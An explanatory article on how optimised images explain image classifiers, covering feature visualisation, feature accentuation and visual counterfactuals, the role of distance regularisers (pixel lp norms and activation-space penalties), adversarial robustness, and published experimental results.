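# Regularisers and fidelity to the input in optimised explanation images

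## How an image is optimised to explain a model

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "iguana" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them on example pictures. Anyone with the model can read the weights, but reading them does not explain why a particular picture received its score.

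Some explanations of a model are themselves images. An optimiser, a procedure that adjusts numbers to raise or lower some quantity, changes an image little by little until a chosen output of the model rises or the model's decision changes. A person then looks at what has changed in the image. The quantity the optimiser tries to raise is called the target score. It may be the activation of one unit deep inside the network, the activation of a whole channel of units, or the logit of a class, which is the raw number the network computes for that class before converting all the scores into probabilities. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, reports better images from logits than from probabilities. One likely reason is that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to lower the scores of other classes, which need not add anything of the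 class itself to the image.

Optimising an image uses gradients, as training does, but it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights, which stay fixed. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) describes this for networks that classify tissue samples. In each round, the network computes the target score for the current image. A backward pass through the network then gives the gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise if each pixel's value rose a little, and the optimiser moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score. The next round starts from the altered image, and a hundred rounds can be enough.

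### Three kinds of optimised image

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the image to maximise the target score. The resulting image shows what a unit or class responds to in general. *Feature Visualization* recommends optimisation over collecting the highest-scoring photographs because it separates the cause of a response from things that merely accompany that cause in photographs. A single optimised image can still mislead. In one of the article's examples, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Further images, optimised to differ from one another, suggested that the unit responded to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a fur-like surface.

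Feature accentuation starts from a real photograph, the seed image, and raises the target score while a penalty keeps the result close to the seed. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduced the method on InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. A photograph of an iguana activates several of that network's class logits, and a heatmap can mark which regions matter to each logit, but not which features in those regions matter. Accentuation makes those features visible by exaggerating them. For a photograph of a barber shop that the network had classified as a truck, raising the "truck" logit showed that the network had responded to a wrinkled curtain as if it were the side of a truck.

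A visual counterfactual also starts from a seed image, but the image is altered so that the model assigns it to a different class, chosen by the user. The idea comes from work on automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. For images, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, turn a cougar into a cheetah. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, alter manipulated faces until a deepfake detector classifies them as real, so that an analyst can see what had made the detector classify them as fake. Counterfactuals overlap with accentuation, since raising a class logit far enough will usually change the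 decision too.

### Three ways to write the problem

Call the seed image x₀, the image under construction x, the target score s(x), and the distance between the two images d(x, x₀). The distance may be a sum of pixel differences or a comparison of activations inside a network. Researchers write the problem in three forms:

- Penalty: maximise s(x) − λ · d(x, x₀).
- Budget: maximise s(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε.
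- Minimum distance: minimise d(x, x₀), subject to the model assigning x to the chosen class.

A regulariser is any device that restricts which images the optimiser can reach. The closeness term is the regulariser that acts on distance from the seed image. In its penalty form, the regularisation strength λ sets how much is subtracted from the score for each unit of distance. In its budget form, ε is the largest distance allowed.

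*Feature Accentuation* uses the penalty form. Boreiko and colleagues chose the budget form because λ has no direct meaning to a user, whereas ε is the size of the permitted change. Counterfactual research usually starts from the minimum-distance form and then relaxes it into a penalty, but the relaxed version often puts λ on the output term instead of the distance term. Wachter and colleagues minimise λ(f(x) − y′)² + d(x, x₀), where f(x) is the model's output and y′ the desired one, and they raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) states the relaxed problem in the same way. In these papers a larger λ lets the image differ more from the seed image, the opposite of the convention used here.

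The penalty, budget and minimum-distance forms correspond closely. Suppose that the penalty form, for some λ, gives an image at distance 2.5 from the seed. No other image within 2.5 can score higher, because its penalty would be no larger and the penalty form would have selected it instead. The same image therefore solves the budget form with ε = 2.5. No nearer image can reach the same score either, so the image also solves the minimum-distance form if the decision flips at exactly that score. The converse does not always hold, because a network's score rises and falls irregularly from image to image, and some budgets have solutions that no value of λ produces. Optimisers also tend to stop at local optima, so forms that share an exact solution can still yield different images.

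### A worked example

Take an image of two pixels and a linear score with weights (3, 4), so that changing the pixels by u and v raises the score by 3u + 4v. Let the penalty be λ times the squared distance. The optimiser maximises

3u + 4v − λ(u² + v²).

At the maximum both derivatives are zero, which gives u = 3/(2λ) and v = 4/(2λ).

| λ | Change (u, v) | Distance | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
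| 0.01 | (150, 200) | 250 | 1,250 |
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The other two forms give the same result. With a budget of 2.5, the best change is 2.5 units along the weights, to (1.5, 2). The smallest change that raises the score by 12.5 is also (1.5, 2). As λ approaches zero, the change grows without limit, and as λ grows, the image returns to the seed. The direction is the same in every row because, for a linear score and this distance, λ affects only how far the image moves. If that direction means nothing to a person, changing λ will not make it meaningful.

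A similar link between a required score and a penalty weight holds for whole collections of images. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) look for the distribution of images that stays closest to natural images while its average score s(x) reaches a level m. This is the natural distribution p(x) multiplied by exp(βs(x)) and rescaled, with m determining β. The most likely image under it maximises s(x) + (1/β) log p(x). This is the penalty form again, with unnaturalness in place of distance from a seed and 1/β in place of λ. Discarding every image that scores below a threshold moves the distribution further from natural images for the same average score. In a two-dimensional toy problem with an average score of 6, Zhou and colleagues measured a departure from the original distribution of 0.42 with the cutoff and 0.31 with the exponential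 weighting, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why the optimiser finds adversarial changes

Without a regulariser, optimisation tends to produce an image that scores very highly but means nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising from noise produced images full of nonsensical, fine-grained patterns that the network responded to strongly. Changes like these, which greatly affect the output but mean nothing to a viewer, are called adversarial.

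The objective does not favour changes that a person could name, and the optimiser can make a vast number of others. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If the score were linear in these values, with weights of average size 0.01, shifting each value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increases the score, would raise it by about 15. Few people would notice the shift. Network layers that skip or pool pixels add to the problem by leaving checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

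Researchers dispute how far this linear picture explains real networks. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes four rival accounts. The first is that adversarial images lie in improbable regions that the training data never covered. The second attributes them to the near-linearity of the networks, and the third to decision boundaries that are tilted and lie close to the data. The fourth is that adversarial patterns are real regularities in the training data, useful for prediction but fragile and invisible to people. If the fourth is right, an adversarial change reveals something the model uses, but in a form people can't read.

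A closeness term does not remove adversarial changes, because they are small already. The minimum-distance form is in fact the standard definition of an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues said so when they proposed counterfactual explanations, calling the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". For the linear case, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived the counterfactual change in closed form. When the score must rise by m and the weights are w, the formula reduces to m · w/(λ + ‖w‖²), with λ here weighting squared distance. The change runs along the weights, as does each step of DeepFool, a standard attack on classifiers, whose step is m · w/‖w‖². The two meet as λ goes to zero. (The paper names a positive λ for an exact match, but in its own formula that value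 leaves the change 4 per cent short for weights of (3, 4).)

Strengthening the closeness term further only replaces hallucinated patterns with another failure, in which the image does not visibly change. Once the penalty outweighs any gain in score, the best image is the seed image itself. With a weaker penalty, the score may rise and the decision may even flip while the picture looks the same. *Feature Accentuation* found both failures in earlier attempts on ordinary networks: hallucinated patterns all over the picture when the optimiser was unconstrained, and no perceptible change when it had to stay near the seed.

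Wachter and colleagues distinguished explanations from attacks in two ways: attack research used unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many variables, and adversarial images lie just outside the space of real images, so they do not depict a possible world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Attacks that alter a single pixel are sparse and visible but still explain nothing, and some adversarial images still work after someone has printed and photographed them, so they can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift argue instead that an explanation alters variables that mean something to people, as income does to a loan applicant, rather than the brightness of one pixel. Freiesleben adds that an adversarial example must be misclassified, so a 9 redrawn until it really is a 7 does not count as one.

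The objection to relying on a distance penalty is convincing, and current definitions reflect it. Ntrougkas and colleagues require a counterfactual to be minimal, salient and plausible, and note that one that is only minimal is an adversarial attack. Plausibility has to come from something other than the distance penalty, such as an image prior, which is an assumption about or learned model of what natural images look like.

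It can also come from the model under study. In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues ran the same budgeted optimisation on an ordinary network and on networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. The ordinary network reached high confidence in the new class with no meaningful change to the picture, while the resistant ones did so only when features of the new class appeared. *Feature Accentuation* obtained recognisable changes from ordinary networks in 2024, although the 2022 result had looked like a reason to restrict the method to resistant models. It did so by penalising distance in an early layer, building the image from frequencies instead of pixels, and averaging the score over random crops. Much of the recent work, including both 2026 counterfactual methods described above, relies on image generators.

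### Closeness and faithfulness

The literature uses "fidelity" for at least two properties of an optimised image. Closeness, or fidelity to the input, is how little the image differs from the seed image. Faithfulness, or fidelity to the model, is how well the image shows what the model responds to. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) reserve "fidelity" for a third property, agreement with the model's prediction, which every successful counterfactual has by construction.

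Adding a third pixel with weight zero to the two-pixel example shows the difference between closeness to the seed and faithfulness to the model. An image that differs from the seed by 0.1 in the third pixel alone is very close to it, but the change has no effect on the model's output. An image that differs by (30, 40, 0) is 50 units away but shows exactly how the model weighs its inputs. In practice, a learned image prior might introduce an irrelevant change by brightening the third pixel whenever the first one brightens, because the two go together in natural pictures. The explanation would then show a change that played no part in the decision.

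Altmeyer and colleagues met the same difficulty with handwritten digits. They trained a simple classifier and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7. The first method penalised only distance from the original 9, and its image was almost indistinguishable from that 9, so it showed a viewer next to nothing about the classifier. The second image looked like an adversarial example. The third resembled a proper 7, but its method searched through a separate generative model, so the shape may come more from the generator than from the classifier.

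Conversely, an optimised image can be faithful to the model without being close to an ordinary input. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies a model that predicts human brain responses. It reports an optimised stimulus that produces a predicted response in a face-selective brain area about four times as strong as a portrait photograph does. The stimulus is not a face in the everyday sense. It correctly shows which inputs the model responds to most strongly, but it is a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary portraits.

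Whether an optimised image is faithful also depends on the question it is used to answer. When *Feature Accentuation* raised the "school bus" logit on the iguana photograph, features of a school bus appeared. They show what that logit responds to, but a viewer could easily conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana, when "school bus" was among the classes that the photograph suppressed most. To address this, the paper masks the result with a map of the regions that contributed to the score in the original photograph. It also acknowledges a conflict that masking does not resolve. Exposing a feature the model wrongly relies on may require an image that departs from the seed, which the closeness term penalises.

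## Measuring distance in pixels

A closeness term needs a rule that turns two images into a single number, their distance. The simplest rules compare the images pixel by pixel. Subtracting the seed image from the altered image gives the change δᵢ in each pixel value. The ℓp distance raises the size of every change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

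With p = 1 this is the sum of the changes, and with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance. The exponent need not be a whole number, and Boreiko and colleagues chose 1.5 for their counterfactuals.

### How the exponent shapes the change

The exponent determines how much each further change to a pixel adds to the distance. Under ℓ1, changing an already altered pixel by another 0.1 adds as much as changing an untouched pixel by 0.1, so the optimiser changes only the few pixels that raise the score most. Under ℓ2, the first small change to an untouched pixel adds almost nothing and each further step adds more, so the optimiser alters nearly every pixel a little.

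For a linear score with weights wᵢ, the size of the best change to each pixel is proportional to |wᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). A pixel with a tenth of another's weight therefore receives a tenth of the change under ℓ2 and a hundredth under ℓ1.5. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, until only the pixel with the largest weight changes.

In the two-pixel example with weights (3, 4), ℓ1.5 therefore divides the change in the ratio 9 to 16. Scaling each change to a budget of 1 gives the following results.

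| Distance | Best change with budget 1 | Gain in score | Change needed for a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, 1) | 4 | (0, 1) |
| ℓ1.5 | (0.44, 0.79) | 4.5 | (0.40, 0.70) |
| ℓ2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (0.48, 0.64) |

The gain grows from row to row only because a budget of 1 allows more change under ℓ2 than under ℓ1. In the last column, the gain is fixed and the rows differ only in how they distribute the change among the pixels.

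In a photograph, thousands of background pixels each have some small weight. Boreiko and colleagues found that ℓ2 changes spread across the whole picture, including parts unrelated to the object. Under ℓ1, the optimiser changed single pixels to extreme, unnatural colours, which appeared as coloured dots on a photograph of a dung beetle. They proposed ℓ1.5 as a compromise.

None of these distances depends on how the changed pixels are arranged, so the same changes give the same distance whether they form a stripe or are scattered like dust. Recolouring a large area gives a large distance, even when a person would find the change simple. One attempt to turn a soccer ball into a tennis ball failed with the ℓ1.5 distance limited to 100, because turning so many black and white pixels yellow would have exceeded that limit.

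### Optimising within an ℓ1.5 budget

The budgeted form of the problem came from earlier work by part of the same group. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) looked within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the seed for the image with the highest classifier confidence in the target class. Boreiko and colleagues kept this form but replaced ℓ2 with ℓ1.5. They also required every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.

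The new distance made the optimisation harder. The usual method takes a gradient step, which may leave the permitted region, and then projects the image back to the nearest permitted one. Fast projections exist for ℓ1 and ℓ2 but not for ℓ1.5. The researchers therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the region. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the target class's log-probability at the current image. This gives a weight wᵢ for every pixel value.
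2. Treat the score as linear with these weights and find the best image in the permitted region. Relative to the seed, each pixel value moves by (|wᵢ|/1.5μ)² in the direction that raises the score, or stops at 0 or 1 if it gets there first. The number μ is the same for the whole image, and its value makes the changes use up the budget exactly.
3. Move the current image part of the way towards that best image. A blend of two permitted images is always permitted too, so no projection is necessary.
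4. Reduce the size of the next move. The fraction starts high and falls as the rounds go on, and it falls faster when progress stalls.

The second step solves the two-pixel problem again, with a limit on how far each pixel can go. Earlier versions of the algorithm ignored the limits of 0 and 1 and cut off any excess afterwards, which gave slightly worse results. Boreiko and colleagues ran 75 rounds from each of five random starting points and kept the image with the highest probability for the target class.

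### Comparing the three distances

The main experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-50 network trained to resist adversarial attacks. The budgets were 400 for ℓ1, 50 for ℓ1.5 and 12 for ℓ2.

| Measure | ℓ1, ε = 400 | ℓ1.5, ε = 50 | ℓ2, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average FID (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Overlap of the changes with the object (0 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
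| Rated realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Rated as adding meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Rated subtle yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

FID compares the statistics of a set of altered images with those of real photographs. A method that changed nothing would do very well on ordinary test photographs, so the reported score is the average of the FID for those photographs and the FID for unusual images from outside the normal test set. ℓ1.5 scores only slightly better than ℓ2, and its lead depends on the network. Before the network's last stage of training, which made it resistant to attacks under several distances at once, ℓ2 had the better (lower) average, 15.6 against 16.4.

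The overlap scores come from 2,048 photographs in which other researchers had outlined the object. In one picture of a Samoyed dog, with "Pomeranian" as the target class, the changes lay on average 0.04 pixels from the dog under ℓ1, 2.85 under ℓ1.5 and 77.82 under ℓ2.

The ratings come from 18 volunteers, all machine-learning researchers who did not work on counterfactuals. For each of 94 images, they marked which properties the ℓ1, ℓ1.5 and ℓ2 versions each had. ℓ1.5 scored higher than ℓ2 on realism (p = 0.02) and subtlety (p = 0.00005), but the two did not differ significantly on meaningful features (p = 0.6). These p-values are rough because the test treats the votes as independent, although the same few people cast many of them. For all three distances, the raters judged most images unrealistic.

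### What unequal budgets do to the comparison

The three budgets look very different, and no choice of numbers could make them fully equivalent. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ1 budget of 400 allows 400 values to move from 0 to 1, while the ℓ1.5 budget allows about 354 and the ℓ2 budget 144. If the optimiser spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each can move by 0.003 under ℓ1, 0.018 under ℓ1.5 and 0.031 under ℓ2. The ℓ1 budget is therefore the loosest for concentrated changes and the tightest for diffuse ones. Changing it to match another budget on one kind of change would widen the gap on the other.

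Boreiko and colleagues chose budgets at which the classifier was usually confident and the changes were visible. They also measured the ℓ1.5 changes in ℓ2 length. The average was 11.0, close to the maximum of 12 that the ℓ2 method was allowed. The comparison is therefore fairly sound, although the slightly smaller ℓ1.5 changes may account for some of that method's advantage in subtlety.

The comparison with ℓ1 is weaker. On the Samoyed picture, the classifier's confidence in "Pomeranian" reached 0.94 under ℓ1.5 and 0.99 under ℓ2, but only 0.33 under ℓ1, so some of the low ratings for ℓ1 may reflect a budget too small to complete the change. A larger budget probably would not have solved the problem with ℓ1, because its images still showed colour artefacts in an example with several budgets.

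A fairer way to set budgets is to choose them so that attacks have the same effect on the model under every distance. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) did this for values of p from 1 to 2 in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. For each network, dataset and p, they chose the budget at which attacks cut the network's accuracy to a third of its normal level. They then measured how concentrated the changes were and how smooth they were, meaning how little blurring altered them. Across nine network designs and four datasets, the best balance between concentration and smoothness came at p between about 1.3 and 1.5. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, clustered around 1.3. Transformer networks mostly did best at 1.4 to 1.5 and varied more.

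This result supports the choice of an intermediate p and suggests that 1.5 is near the upper end of the useful range. However, Duhme and colleagues studied attacks, and nobody rated their images as explanations. Their measurements also depended on the optimiser. The linear formula predicts that concentration peaks at p = 1, but they measured the peak near p = 1.3, partly because they had to use a different algorithm at exactly p = 1.

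### Why the classifier must resist attacks

The choice of distance matters less than the choice of network. Using an ℓ2 budget, Augustin and colleagues got high confidence without meaningful changes to the image, and concluded that counterfactuals can be made directly in pixels only if the network resists attacks. Boreiko and colleagues later found the same failure on an ordinary network.

Networks acquire this resistance through adversarial training. For each training image, an attack finds the small change that most increases the network's error, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) explain that the resulting robust classifier can no longer rely on features that people cannot see, so a large rise in a class score has to come from a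 visible change. By raising class scores with plain gradient steps, they gave horses zebra stripes without a separate image generator. The visible change need not be on the animal, however. One of their robust horse-and-zebra classifiers apparently relied on the background, and raising its class scores did not produce a meaningful translation.

The quality of the counterfactuals depends on both the strength and the kind of adversarial training. Boreiko and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Training against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.1 was too weak to give good counterfactuals, sizes from 0.25 to 0.75 worked about equally well, and artefacts increased again at 1.0. On ImageNet, a network trained against attacks that limit only the largest change to any pixel had an average FID of 23.8 for ℓ1.5 images. One more pass of training against several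 kinds of attack lowered this to 15.1.

Making a network robust lowers its accuracy. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 96.2% of test images correctly and an adversarially trained one 90.8%. Augustin and colleagues raised this to 93.5% by also training the network to give low-confidence predictions for attacked images from outside its classes. The drop was much larger on ImageNet, from 76.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 57.5% for the robust version that Boreiko and colleagues explained. The robust ImageNet model that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate their pictures was only 45% accurate.

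Later methods have loosened the requirement for a robust classifier. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) proposes a way to make an ordinary classifier behave robustly without changing its weights. Other methods rely on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and *Feature Accentuation* also worked without a robust classifier. These methods do not refute the observation behind the requirement, and *Counterfactual Training* (2026) still describes counterfactuals as more meaningful when the underlying model is more robust.

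### Whether the pictures describe an ordinary model

Most people who want an explanation have an ordinary classifier, but a picture optimised on a robust classifier shows what the robust one responds to, and the two can differ systematically. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. It also shows theoretically that training against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks increases reliance on spurious features, which accompany a class in the training data without belonging to it. A counterfactual from a robust network may therefore exaggerate a background cue that matters much less to the ordinary one.

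Using both networks at once does not fully solve the problem. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) guided a diffusion model with the gradient of a robust classifier, after turning that gradient to within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient. At exactly 30 degrees, a step of length 1 moves 0.87 along the ordinary gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it, in a direction set by the robust classifier. The step still raises the ordinary classifier's score, but the change a person sees may come from the robust one. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) observed meaningful-looking changes even when the network under study was untrained, with random weights.

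A cue found on a robust network is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on the ordinary one. Boreiko and colleagues did this for "granny smith", the ImageNet class for a green apple. When they optimised images towards this class, letter-like shapes kept appearing, although hardly any of the training photographs contained text in the scene. They found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 training photographs, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. They then added the iStockphoto watermark to test photographs and ran three networks on them.

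| Network | "Granny smith" labels that were correct, without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (ordinary, more accurate) | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The cue also affected both ordinary networks, and the drop was larger for the ordinary ResNet-50 than for the robust network in which the cue was found. The absolute effect is modest. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 30,000 images, 30 of them photographs of the apple. If so, the ordinary ResNet-50's false "granny smith" labels rose from 3 to 22. The watermark is seldom enough on its own to determine the label, but it pushes some unrelated pictures into the class.

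The same method exposed diving cages as a cue for "white shark" and anglers' fingers as a cue for "tench", a freshwater fish. Images made with ℓ2 showed the same cues as those made with ℓ1.5, but images made with ℓ1 had too many artefacts to be useful.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, extended the search to all of ImageNet. They started from a plain grey image and changed it, within an ℓ2 budget of 30, to raise components of a robust network's class scores. With the help of human labellers, they identified 322 spurious features in 233 classes. For each of 100 of these features, they collected 75 real photographs that showed the feature without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. They then measured how well each network's confidence separated these photographs from real members of the class, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.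 The robust network scored 0.630. Ordinary networks trained on the same data scored between 0.803 and 0.882, so they shared the weakness to a lesser degree. Part of that gap arises because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs from those that most strongly activated the robust network's own spurious components.

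## Measuring distance inside a network

Pixel distances treat an image as a list of unrelated numbers. The alternative is to run the seed image and the altered image through a neural network and compare what a layer computes for each. A layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. If h(x) stands for the activations of one chosen layer, the distance becomes

d(x, x₀) = ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

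which is the straight-line distance between two lists of activations instead of two lists of pixels. A backward pass still gives the gradient for every pixel, so the optimiser works as before. Only the cost of each change is different.

### Why faint stripes matter

*Feature Accentuation* illustrates the difference with three grey images. Suppose each is 10 by 10 pixels. One is 0.50 everywhere, another is 0.52 everywhere, and the third alternates between the two values in one-pixel columns. The uniform greys differ by 0.02 in all 100 pixels, so their ℓ2 distance is √(100 × 0.02²) = 0.20. The striped image differs from each of them by 0.02 in only 50 pixels, so its distance from each is √(50 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.14. The striped image is therefore closer to each uniform grey than they are to each other, although a person would probably see no difference between the uniform greys and would notice the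 stripes.

Early layers of image classifiers contain filters that respond to edges. The simplest such filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. It gives zero everywhere on a uniform image, so the distance between the two greys in the filter's output is zero. On the striped image, each of the 90 neighbouring pairs differs by 0.02, so the distance from the stripes to either grey is √(90 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.19.

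| Pair of images | Pixel distance | Distance after the edge filter |
|---|---|---|
| Grey 0.50 and grey 0.52 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Stripes and either grey | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In the early layers of a real network, the striped image was also far from the uniform ones. A faint pattern across the whole background can therefore raise the target score while adding little to a pixel penalty. A penalty on early activations is much larger for such a pattern but still allows smooth changes in brightness. Maps of the changed pixels in *Feature Accentuation* are consistent with this, showing patterned background changes under a pixel penalty and smooth ones under a penalty on activations.

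### The accentuation loss

Feature accentuation combines this distance with the target score. At each step the optimiser tries to increase

s(τ(x)) − λ · ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖.

As before, s is the target score, x the image under construction and λ the regularisation strength. The transformation τ is a random crop plus a little noise, and each step averages the result over 16 draws of τ. The activations h come from an early layer of the model under study, usually mixed3a for InceptionV1.

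The same τ acts on both images. If the crop shows the iguana's head, the penalty compares it with the same crop of the seed photograph, under the same noise. With separate crops, the activations would differ before the optimiser had changed anything, and the penalty would push one part of the photograph to resemble another. Noise also affects the balance between the two terms. Moderate noise tends to concentrate the changes in fewer areas, while a lot of noise lets the penalty dominate, so the picture does not visibly change.

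The penalty uses the distance rather than its square, which changes the effect of λ. In the two-pixel example with weights (3, 4), moving along the weights raises the score by 5 per unit of distance. If λ is above 5, any move adds more to the penalty than to the score, so the image stays at the seed. If λ is below 5, the image moves away without limit. The squared penalty in the earlier example gave a finite change for every λ. With a real network, the image can settle at a finite distance from the seed because the score does not keep rising at a constant rate.

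### Choosing the layer

*Feature Accentuation* compared penalties at different depths of InceptionV1, from the pixels to one of the last layers. The pixel penalty produced weak patterns across the whole image but no meaningful change. Penalties on early layers gave similar results, strengthening details that already drove the logit and leaving most of the background alone. Penalties on late layers allowed distortions and hallucinated features.

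The researchers made this comparison by inspecting example pictures themselves. They tried to make it fair by testing six values of λ at each depth and keeping the most natural-looking result. When they measured how closely a picture's activations follow those of real photographs, the choice of layer had only a small effect, with the earliest and latest layers slightly worse. For four other networks, they used the layer about a quarter of the way through. They also observed that the best layer seems to depend on where the accentuated unit lies, so a quarter of the depth is only a starting point.

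An older technique, feature inversion, explains why late layers allow distortions by finding different images that produce matching activations at a layer. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) started from noise and adjusted the image until its activations matched those of a given photograph. The objective contained only the distance between activations and a mild preference for smooth images with pixel values in a normal range. They repeated this with 100 photographs at 20 stages of a network modelled on AlexNet, a classifier from 2012.

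The first few layers preserved almost all of the image. Every convolutional layer preserved a recognisable photograph, though deeper layers gave blurrier ones. The layers after them preserved parts of the object but not their arrangement. Reconstructing a photograph of a flamingo from the last layers produced several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. These pictures produced nearly the same activations as the original. At the final layer, the remaining difference averaged 8.5% of the typical difference between two photographs.

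With a much weaker preference for smoothness, the match improved to 5.3%, but the pictures barely resembled natural images. A late layer can therefore match on both a rearranged flamingo and something close to noise. It still retains some information about the input, however. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from activations, and it recovered colours and rough outlines even from the predicted class probabilities. Some of that detail may come from what the second network had learned about photographs in general.

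Feature inversion and accentuation are closely related. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) optimise an image towards a chosen pattern of activations. They call the result an inversion if the optimisation starts from noise and an accentuation if it starts from a photograph.

The inversion results matter for the penalty because, in most classifiers, the logit depends on the image only through each layer's activations. Two images with the same activations in the penalised layer receive the same score and the same penalty, so neither term favours the more natural image. Such pairs are rare at early layers and common at late ones, where the image the optimiser reaches depends on the starting point and the other regularisers. Random crops leave fewer such pairs, because the activations must then match for every crop.

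Tests on people support the same conclusion. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by Feather and colleagues (2023), who made such matching images, known as metamers, for more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could still make some sense of images that matched an early layer, but those that matched a deep layer looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. Adversarially training the network helped more than any other remedy but did not fully solve the problem. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports a similar sharp decline at late layers when other networks, rather than people, do the classifying.

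### The perceptual ball

Researchers had penalised activations in counterfactuals before accentuation. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) considered two reasons why the smallest change that flips a decision is usually scattered over the picture instead of falling on the object. Tiny changes to very many pixels can add up, as in a linear model, and a deep network can amplify a small change at every layer until it is enormous at the output.

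A penalty on the activations of several layers should suppress the second cause, because it charges for the change as it grows. Elliott and colleagues minimise

(M(x) − T)² + λ′ · Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − hₗ(x₀)‖² + λ · ‖x − x₀‖².

M(x) is the margin, the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. It is negative once the decision has flipped, and the target T was −2 in most experiments. The middle term, with a weight of 10,000, sums the squared changes in activations across a range of the classifier's own layers. The last term, with a weight of 1, is an ordinary pixel penalty. The name "perceptual ball" comes from the budget form, in which the image must stay within a fixed activation distance of the seed.

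On VGG-19, a classifier from 2014, the changes concentrated on the object and became more compact as the penalty covered more and higher layers, but they remained invisible. Elliott and colleagues concluded that both causes are real, because many tiny changes can still add up to a new decision when amplification is suppressed. To make the changes visible, they turned the size of the change at each pixel into a blurred heatmap and tested it as they would any other heatmap.

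| Test | Pixel penalty only | With activation penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in boxing the object (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Score left as marked pixels turn grey (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Score regained as marked pixels return to a blurred image (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Highest point lies on the object | 81.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

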